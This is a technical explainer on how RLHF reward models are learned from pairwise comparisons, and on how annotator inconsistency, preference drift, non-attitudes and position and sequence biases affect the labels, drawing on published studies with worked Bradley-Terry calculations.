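# Learning Reward Models from Annotators Whose Preferences Shift During Labeling

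## How a reward model is learned and what it assumes about annotators

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system. Developers train it on the judgments of annotators, people who read two responses to the same request and record which is better. Developers then use the scores to adjust a chatbot to produce more of the responses people would choose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

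The standard method makes the convenient assumption that an annotator's preferences stay fixed throughout labeling. But an annotator may judge responses for weeks, and the work itself may change what looks good to them. How much this matters depends on how the method converts labels into scores.

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng, et al., 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a system's objective from comparisons between behaviors instead of from numerical rewards. Comparisons suit people well because someone who could not write a good poem can usually still say which of two poems is better.

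### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on high-quality examples of the task. They then give it prompts (users' requests), have it write two responses to each, ask annotators which one they prefer, and train the reward model on these choices. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

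Annotators can be asked for more than a binary choice. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. The developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, as Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The reward model is trained on triplets of a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Language models now supply many of these labels in place of people, though the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is not public.

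To get from triplets to scores, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward r and sets

P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap.

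If annotators choose response a over response b 70% of the time, solving the formula for the reward gap gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% share gives about 2.2. Gaps add, so if b also beats a third response c 70% of the time, the gap between a and c is about 1.69. The model then predicts that a beats c about 84% of the time, even if no one has compared them.

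In practice, the reward comes from a neural network. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response, and train the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the triplets. Each label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Suppose a pair has 100 labels, 70 of them for a. While the two scores are equal, every label pushes with force 0.5, so the total force is 35 in a's favor and 15 against, and a gap opens between the scores. When the gap reaches 0.85, the 70 labels push with force 0.3 and the other 30 with force 0.7. Both totals are then 21, so the gap stops changing.

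Real datasets seldom have 100 labels on one pair, and often have just one. A single label shows which response the annotator preferred but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF must therefore infer strength entirely from how the network generalizes across comparisons. The network has to estimate the 70% share in the example from labels on similar pairs, given by other people or at other times.

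Some versions of the formula include a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the reward gap: P = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at a very large β the annotator almost always picks the response with the higher reward. Doubling β has the same effect on the labels as doubling every reward, so most researchers set β to 1. Label noise is the variation in the labels given to the same pair when P stays fixed.

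### What developers do with the scores

A trained reward model can score new responses without an annotator. Some developers have the language model write several responses to each prompt and fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty with weight λ keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on.

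Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They start from the known result that, under the penalty, the best possible language model gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r = λ log(new probability / original probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO puts the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the triplets. The language model then serves as its own reward model, and DPO makes the same assumptions about the people who chose as the Bradley-Terry formula does.

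### What unlimited labels would settle

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, stress that identifiability depends on how the choices arise, not on the learning algorithm. If two different rewards produce the same choice probabilities, neither more labels nor a better learning algorithm can distinguish them.

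When annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, a known choice probability gives a known reward gap, because each value of σ corresponds to exactly one gap. If they compare four responses to one prompt, a with b, b with c, and c with d, those three gaps give all the others by addition. If they compare only a with b and c with d, nothing links the two pairs, and Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data will then rank a against c. The comparisons have to connect all the responses. Once they do, and the number of labels on each compared pair keeps growing, the estimated rewards converge on the true ones. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) restate this result for a fixed number of items in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

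Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine that prompt's rewards only up to an unknown constant. Adding the same constant to all of those rewards leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same best language model under the penalty. The constant multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, and rescaling the weights into probabilities removes that factor.

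Noise in the labels helps a reward model learn how much better one response is than another. An annotator who never wavered would always choose the better response, whether it was slightly or vastly better, so the labels would not show the size of the gap. Knox and colleagues prove that without noise, comparisons based on total reward are not guaranteed to identify the best behavior.

The classical theory gives every item its own free score and assumes many comparisons among the items. A reward model for a chatbot is a single network that scores every response to every prompt, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the older results do not apply to it directly. The network itself partly connects the data, since it processes similar texts in similar ways. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from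 Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity for this case. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, the best-connected dataset, reached 78% accuracy, while those trained on two poorly connected datasets with larger reward gaps reached 74% to 75%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, although that data is less connected than SHP and has larger gaps. Connectivity therefore matters in practice, but it is not the only factor.

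### What the result asks of annotators

All of this rests on a particular picture of the person giving the labels. The picture has three parts:

- There is one fixed reward behind all the labels. Rafailov and colleagues write of a static dataset that comes from a single hidden reward.
- Given that reward, the labels are independent of one another. Han and colleagues and Bong and Rinaldo both build this into their models. An annotator who has picked the left-hand response four times running, and now picks the right-hand one to even things out, breaks it.
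- The items an annotator saw earlier have no influence on the current choice. A mediocre response gets the same treatment after ten terrible ones as after ten excellent ones.

Few papers state the last of these assumptions explicitly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It assumes that the human evaluator is "stateless", and contrasts this with work by Kausik and colleagues in which choices depend on a hidden internal state, something like a mood, that changes over time.

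Training still converges, with no warning, when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that it settles on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. In one simulation, they altered the choice probabilities so that no set of rewards could reproduce them. The learned rewards converged as smoothly as before, but with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 in the unaltered case.

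Some violations show up in the labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition: a single reward can reproduce the choices only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time and c beats a 60% of the time, the sum is about 2.1, so no three rewards will fit. But passing this test proves little about the annotators, because a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats can satisfy the condition perfectly, and the fitted reward then includes the habit. An influence that builds up during labeling could go undetected in the same way.

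### Clock time and history

A more general description drops the three assumptions and lets each label depend on what came before:

P(label | pair, history).

An annotator's history is everything the annotator has seen and chosen before the current comparison. For a given sequence of pairs, the probability of the whole sequence of labels is the product of each label's probability given its pair and the annotator's history. This holds for any annotator, by the chain rule of probability. The standard method replaces each of these probabilities with σ(r(a) − r(b)), which does not depend on the history. Shuffling the dataset therefore leaves the training objective unchanged, so training does not use any information in the order of the labels.

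Preferences can also depend on clock time, which is different from depending on what an annotator has already labeled. If a news story breaks on Tuesday and makes a certain joke tasteless, every annotator who hears of it will judge the joke differently on Wednesday, whatever they have labeled so far. The reward is then r_t(a), where t is the date. By contrast, an annotator who has read 200 cautious refusals in a row may come to find them irritating, while a colleague working at the same hour on other material does not. In that case the reward is r(a; h), where h is the annotator's history.

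Preference drift is a systematic change over time in the probability that an annotator chooses one response over another. It can occur when preferences depend on the date or on the annotator's labeling history. One way to separate these causes is to give two groups of annotators the same items on the same day in different orders. If only the date matters, the two groups' labels should agree apart from noise. A single annotator's record doesn't allow this comparison, because the annotator's history grows as time passes.

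### Where drift can enter the pipeline

Commercial labeling creates many opportunities for both kinds of dependence. Annotators judge many examples in sequence, and Lambert lists the resulting shift in their preferences, along with the practice of treating the examples as independent, among the influences that reward modeling leaves out. Lambert also says that a small contract, worth around $500,000, delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend part of the first weeks narrowing down what they want, so early and late labels may not follow quite the same standard. Larger efforts go through more rounds, such as the 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

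The responses also change with each round of training, because developers prefer comparisons between responses from the current version of the model. Each model has its own patterns of writing, so labels on another model's output are less useful. Someone who stays on the project for six weeks may be judging noticeably better responses by the end, and comparing them with the earlier ones they remember. If that person's labels change, the cause could be the new responses, the revised instructions or a change in the person.

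When annotators label a longer conversation by giving a preference at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the response they chose, so each choice helps determine the next pair they see. Two annotators who start from the same prompt can have quite different conversation histories a few turns later.

Checking for any of this afterwards requires records that the standard method does not use. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues allow each comparison to include the annotator's identity and the time of the session, but a dataset that keeps only the triplets omits both. The 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still lists how repetitive labeling shifts an annotator's preferences as an open question about preference data.

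## Drift, noise and missing preferences

Even when a dataset records who gave each label and when, researchers can learn little about an annotator's stability unless the annotator labels some items twice. In three recent studies that repeated items, annotators contradicted themselves on between a quarter and a third of the repeats. These contradictions don't necessarily mean that the annotators' preferences changed.

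An annotator who labels the same comparison differently in January and March may have a stable preference that the labels reflect only some of the time, which is ordinary label noise. The preference may also have changed between the two months. Or the annotator may have had no preference either time and chosen an answer because the task required one. Developers would want to treat these cases differently. More labels will average out noise, but they help much less when a preference has changed, since the average of the January and March labels may not match the annotator's preference in either month. More labels can't help at all when the annotator has no preference.

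### What an agreement rate shows

Suppose an annotator chooses response a over response b with probability p₁ on the first occasion and p₂ on the second, and has forgotten the first choice by then. The two labels agree with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For an annotator who picks a 80% of the time on both occasions, this comes to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The preference hasn't moved at all, yet the labels conflict 32% of the time. Quite different annotators produce the same figure:

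| Annotator | Agreement | Switches from a to b | Switches from b to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: picks a 80% of the time on both occasions | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Drifting: picks a 90% of the time at first, 72.5% later | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Often without a preference: always picks the same response on 36% of pairs, tosses a coin on the rest | 68% | 16% | 16% |

Drift makes switches in one direction more common than switches in the other. The share of labels that switch from a to b, minus the share that switch from b to a, always equals p₁ − p₂. This difference is zero for the stable annotator and 17.5 percentage points for the drifting one. To pool many pairs, researchers need a direction that means the same thing in all of them, such as "toward the more cautious response". Even then, if half the annotators drift one way and half the other, the switches cancel and researchers miss the drift.

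Noise and missing preferences are harder to tell apart. With three labels per pair, all three match 52% of the time for both the stable annotator and the one who often tosses a coin. A fourth label separates them only slightly, with all four matching 41% of the time for the stable annotator and 44% for the coin-tosser.

Perfect agreement between an annotator's repeated labels doesn't prove that the annotator has a preference. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will never contradict an earlier label if the responses stay on the same sides.

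### How often annotators contradict themselves

People give consistent answers on some tasks. In *Deja Vu*, Williams, Goh and colleagues (2017) asked 402 people to count objects in a series of ten images, either flowers on plant specimens or instances of the Greek letter tau on papyri. One image appeared twice, and most people gave the same count both times.

Judgments about language are less steady, although researchers rarely check. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar et al., 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. The researchers also had people label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their labels 74.2% of the time. The rate was 80.5% for deciding whether an expression refers to anything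 (the "it" in "it is raining" does not), 74.4% for spotting offensive language, 72.6% for judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 69.2% for classifying sentiment.

All 16 people had rates between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result. But the researchers chose items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the rate for ordinary items is probably higher.

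An earlier experiment on hate speech gave almost the same figure. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), bilingual annotators labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, and repeated the task two to eight weeks later. The 22 who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time. Half of the texts changed language between rounds, from English to German or the reverse, but this didn't reduce agreement.

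In that experiment, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, a much higher rate than for individual labels. This is evidence against a large shift shared by the annotators, which would have changed the majority labels too. But one annotator repeated only 20% of their labels. With two possible answers, stable noise and random guessing both give an expected agreement of at least 50%, so something systematic must have happened. That annotator may have adopted a very different standard or mixed up the answer options, whose order the researchers shuffled.

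If noise around a stable preference were the only cause of inconsistency, consistency wouldn't depend on the time between an annotator's first and second labels. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, one with gaps of minutes to days and the other with gaps of one week to a month. Drift could explain this, but so could forgetting, since people who remember their first answer can repeat it. In the hate-speech experiment, agreement did not decline further after the first two weeks, which fits forgetting better than steady drift, though the data are limited.

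The repeat test closest to RLHF appeared in October 2026 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which examines whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer in each pair drew on their personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). A stable annotator who picks one side 80% of the time would repeat their choice at the same rate.

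Strong preferences were more consistent than weak ones. When people had first called an answer "much better", they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, because a larger reward gap makes choices more consistent. If noise were the only cause, those rates would correspond to probabilities of about 85% and 71% of choosing the higher-reward answer, or reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers still considered the weak preferences too inconsistent to use, and kept only 291 clear ones for their reward model.

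None of this shows whether the ten people drifted. To find out, one would have to check which way the 24 changed judgments went. Some may have moved only to "about the same", which the scale allowed. But suppose all 24 had switched sides, 18 toward the answer without memories and 6 toward the one with memories. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so it would be evidence of drift, while a 12–12 split would not.

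Annotators aren't always this inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. This is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would fall within a point of each other about half the time. Judging how similar two responses are is also a narrower task than judging which is better, so annotators have less room to change their criterion.

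### Answers without opinions

Political scientists encountered missing preferences long before RLHF. In 1964 Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Psychologists have studied a less extreme case called constructed preference, in which people form a judgment when asked, based on whatever is salient, instead of recalling a settled attitude. This would explain why people can choose one option over another yet give the rejected one a higher score, or why a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate.

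Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to AI training. They argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that many comparisons draw on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They also accept that someone who picks a over b in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they worry that the same variation could come from a person with no preference, or from one whose choices follow something irrelevant, such as the wording of the prompt.

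Constructed preferences make the distinction between noise and drift less clear. If what stands out to the annotator varies haphazardly, the labels scatter around a constant rate and look like noise. If it changes steadily during labeling, the labels drift, even though the annotator never had a settled preference to move away from.

### The repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed two public datasets to look for these problems. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with chatbots. Participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100.

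Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for very similar prompts that the same person had rated more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 (19.9%). This is a shaky estimate of instability because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical responses to identical prompts. In the others, people may just have liked one text more than the other. The estimate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but covered 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

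The researchers then narrowed the 136 to 44 exact repeats, with the same person, prompt, response and model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. But pairs that differed by less than 15 points had already been excluded, so all 44 were inconsistent by construction and can't show how often people contradict themselves.

A better guide to that is a different set of 44 cases, which Kirk and colleagues themselves examined without selecting for disagreement. In each case, one person rated identical responses to the same prompt, usually because two related models gave the same answer. The median difference between the ratings was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Most of these people saw the identical responses together, so the figures mainly reflect imprecision in using the slider.

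Some of the exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues studied may also have appeared side by side. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rate two responses from the same model together, and the two can be identical. A large gap between the scores of identical responses would be strange, but it wouldn't be a change over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues read each of the 44 cases and sorted them into four categories. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the case.

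| Category | Cases | Mean difference in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

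The examples are persuasive, since a stable view of a greeting could hardly produce scores of both 10 and 100. The percentages are much less convincing as measurements. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of the criteria for that classification. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical ratings.

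Reading the items may not reveal the cause. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two experts to mark the items in their four tasks as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their final categories did not explain which items people had labeled inconsistently.

Drift is also missing from the four categories. If the scores of 10, 50 and 100 came in that order, the annotator might have become more generous or learned to expect less of a greeting. The classification depends on how far apart the scores are but not on their order, so it would count a steady rise as a non-attitude.

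### Wording and harm ratings

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has no exact repeats. In it, 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how much harm a helpful answer could do. Each person saw the prompts in a different random order, and the median session took 65 minutes.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be the same request in different words. On those three, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

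This is evidence that wording affects ratings, not that ratings change over time. Part of the effect may be a considered response to the wording, since people apparently agreed that the first reactor prompt was worse. The group rated it about 15 points higher than the second, while the averages for the other two equivalent pairs were within about a point of each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues also link inconsistency with milder judgments. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

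inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same size from that annotator's ratings.

Annotators with a ratio below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that less stable annotators are more permissive, which would bias the combined ratings in one direction.

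However, the ratio does not measure whether a person would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Li and colleagues built their dataset to cover graded levels of harm, so prompts on the same theme can range from fairly innocent to alarming. Someone who rates every prompt about child harm 90, and is just as uniform within other themes, has a ratio near 0. Someone who rates each prompt by its severity, whatever the theme, can have a ratio near 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The correlation may only reflect a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge case by case.

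The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11.

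The two counts total 28 of 150 prompts, or about 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure adds the results of two opposite filters. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flips 17 labels, or 11.3%. This figure still needs to be compared with the effect of removing half of the annotators at random, because the dataset deliberately favors borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority. The flips also don't show which of the two labels is right.

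### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation for all these contradictions, that annotators weren't paying attention. They report that the contradictions vary with content and wording, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items.

The hate-speech experiment allows a rough test of whether inattention explains the inconsistency. If annotators are perfectly consistent when they pay attention but guess on a fraction g of the items in each round, they agree with themselves whenever they are attentive both times and half the time otherwise. Their agreement is then (1 + (1 − g)²) / 2, and g would have to be 0.3 to give the observed 74.5%. Someone who guessed that often would fail each attention check 15% of the time and would have only a 27% chance (0.85⁸) of passing all eight. Of the 28 people who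 completed both rounds, 22 (79%) passed them all. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless people paid far more attention to the checks than to the other items, which is possible because the checks were blatant examples of hate speech. Abercrombie and colleagues still list inattention as a possible cause of some of the inconsistency in their later study.

Another objection is that developers could handle the problem statistically, by giving each annotator and each item its own reliability parameter and using the fitted model to decide which labels to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that their four categories need different treatments rather than one noise model with more parameters. For instance, they would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but for constructed preferences they would improve how questions are asked. They add that inconsistency skews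 toward milder harm ratings, and that standard noise models handle this skew badly.

The reply is only partly convincing. When the reliability parameter is 0, a label has no effect on the learned reward, which is just what they recommend for a non-attitude. The evidence for a lean toward milder ratings also depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio. They are right, though, that reliability alone cannot represent a bias. Multiplying the reward gap by a positive number never changes which response is ahead. A bias requires an extra term:

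P(a chosen over b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b)) + c),

where c could be a liking for certain wording, or a shift in the annotator's standards since last week. Nothing prevents developers from writing down such a model, but ordinary labels may not be enough to fit it. If annotators choose a 60% of the time, the cause could be a real reward gap, or no gap at all and a bias toward a. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels by their measures would produce a better reward model.

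## Order effects and fatigue

Position can bias a label even though it is irrelevant to which response is better. Annotators may favor the response shown on the left or at the top. Earlier comparisons may change how good later responses look. Labels may also depend on when a comparison comes in a session, because the annotator may be fresh at the start and practiced or tired later.

Researchers have measured how left or right placement affects the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. But nearly all the evidence on the effects of the preceding item and of time spent in a session comes from people who rated, classified or described single items, so it applies to preference labels only by analogy.

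### Left and right

Annotators who favor the response they see first have a bias, so the Bradley-Terry formula needs an extra term, δ:

P(first response chosen) = σ(gap + δ).

Here the gap is the first response's reward minus the second's, and δ is the advantage of appearing first. A negative δ means appearing second is an advantage. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) credits this extension of the Bradley-Terry model to Davidson and Beaver, who published it in 1977.

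Suppose annotators always see response a first and choose it 70% of the time. These labels show only that the gap and δ add up to 0.85. Now suppose other annotators see the same pair with the sides swapped, and 60% of them choose a. This gives two equations:

gap + δ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

gap − δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap is half the sum, about 0.63, and δ is half the difference, about 0.22. Without the position effect, annotators would choose response a about 65% of the time. Between two equally good responses, they would choose the first one 55.5% of the time. A developer who had data from only the original arrangement would overestimate the gap by about a third.

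Developers can also randomize the order of the two responses and fit the usual model without δ. This stops the bias from favoring either response, but a strong bias still makes the two look more alike than they are. In the example, annotators would choose response a 65% of the time overall, and the fitted gap would be 0.62, which is almost right. With a δ of 2, they would choose it 93% of the time when it came first and 20% when it came second, or 57% overall, and the fitted gap would shrink to 0.27.

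A reward model scores each response separately and does not receive the response's position as input, so it can learn a position bias only when position correlates with something in the text. For instance, if the newest version of a chatbot always appears on the left, the reward model will add δ to the value of that version's writing style. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues name presentation order as an influence on labels that a model should not learn.

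### How strongly people favor a side

The cleanest way to measure δ is to have each person judge a pair in both orders. Take the chance that they choose the response in the first position both times, and divide it by the chance that they choose the one in the second position both times. If the two labels are independent, this ratio equals e^(2δ), whatever the gap. In the example, the chances are 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Their ratio is 1.56, which again gives a δ of 0.22.

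Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran such a test with crowd workers on 750 pairs of chatbot answers. They report only the larger of the two shares, which was 20%, so the ratio is unknown. They compare it with the roughly 25% that random clicking would produce. But 20% is also compatible with no position bias, because an annotator without that bias who picks the better response 72% of the time would choose whichever response came first both times on 20% of pairs (0.72 × 0.28).

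Public preference datasets are much larger, but few of them contain swapped pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. They suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators had rated each response for helpfulness before choosing, and they rated the second higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. These ratings are consistent with the second responses being better, but a preference for the most recently read text could have affected the ratings too.

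The same problem affects a successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 comparisons. It reports an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), and concludes that position bias is low. But annotators leaned toward the first response by 0.128 on coding tasks, and slightly toward the second on everything else. With 8,857 coding tasks, the standard error is about 0.02, so the lean on coding is not chance. It could come from the annotators or from models being placed unevenly between the two positions. An average near zero could also result from a bias that offset uneven placement. *PerSo* (2026) similarly urges caution about its own human labels, because the correct answer mostly appeared second.

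A change on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange gives more direct evidence that position affects choices. In August 2009, the network switched from listing answers with equal scores in chronological order to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) uses the change as a natural experiment and finds that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers, so it is probably weaker when there are only two. An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled all the data.

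Annotators may also differ in how much they favor a side. In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), side A's share of wins ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators. If they all judged the same pairs, the placement of the better items can't explain this 17-point difference, although differences in taste or in the use of ties might. If annotators do differ in how much they favor a side, a single δ for everyone could be too simple.

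The interface itself sometimes gives one side an advantage. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding tool built to collect programmers' preferences. Users accept the top suggestion by pressing Tab and the bottom one by pressing Shift and Tab together. The tool randomizes which model's suggestion goes on top and records the arrangement, so one could estimate δ from the votes.

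Other researchers leave δ out of the model. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates chatbots from human votes with a Bradley-Terry model that adds terms inside σ for differences in length and formatting. These terms matter, since the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The formula always puts the left-hand answer first but includes no constant for the left side, although that would add only one parameter.

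Language-model judges have a clearer bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders in 4.2%. If all the judges shared one δ, it would be about 0.64, nearly three times the figure in the worked example. Two small, older models had the strongest bias. These results are weak evidence about people, but they matter wherever language models supply the labels.

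*JABER* (2026) points out that when a second person or model checks an annotator's label for a comparison, agreement between the two may reflect a shared preference for one position rather than independent confirmation.

### The influence of the previous item

The previous item can push the next judgment in either direction. In a contrast effect, an answer looks worse after an excellent one and better after a terrible one. In assimilation, the annotator anchors on the last score and adjusts too little, so a good answer raises the score of the next one. The gambler's fallacy depends more on the previous labels than on the content. An annotator who expects a balance of yes and no starts to feel, after several yeses, that a no is due.

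Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing data from crowd workers. They predicted each label from the one before it:

label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + noise.

The expert label represents the label the item should get. If workers judge each item only on its content, β₁, the coefficient on the previous label, is zero. A positive β₁ points to assimilation, and a negative one to contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version, in which β₁ changes the log odds of a yes. They also controlled for how often each worker answered yes overall.

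Two of the tasks had binary labels. In textual entailment, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, and in event ordering, they decided which of two events happened first. After excluding workers who gave every item the same label, which hides any effect of the sequence, Mathur and colleagues found a β₁ of −0.19 for entailment and −0.51 for event ordering. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, the figures were −0.17 and −0.57. If these more accurate workers would answer yes to an item half the time after a no, they would answer yes after a yes only 46% of the time for entailment and 36% for event ordering.

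Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could produce these negative coefficients. Cases where a worker mislabeled the previous item could help separate them, because the gambler's fallacy depends on the label the worker gave, while contrast depends on what the item was really like. Experience may not protect people from the fallacy, since Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of it in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

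In event ordering, as in preference comparison, the worker picks one of two options, but event ordering has a correct answer. If preference annotators behave the same way as these workers, they will tend to avoid the side they have just chosen. If responses are randomly assigned to sides, this would hurt good and bad responses equally often, so it would act mostly as noise.

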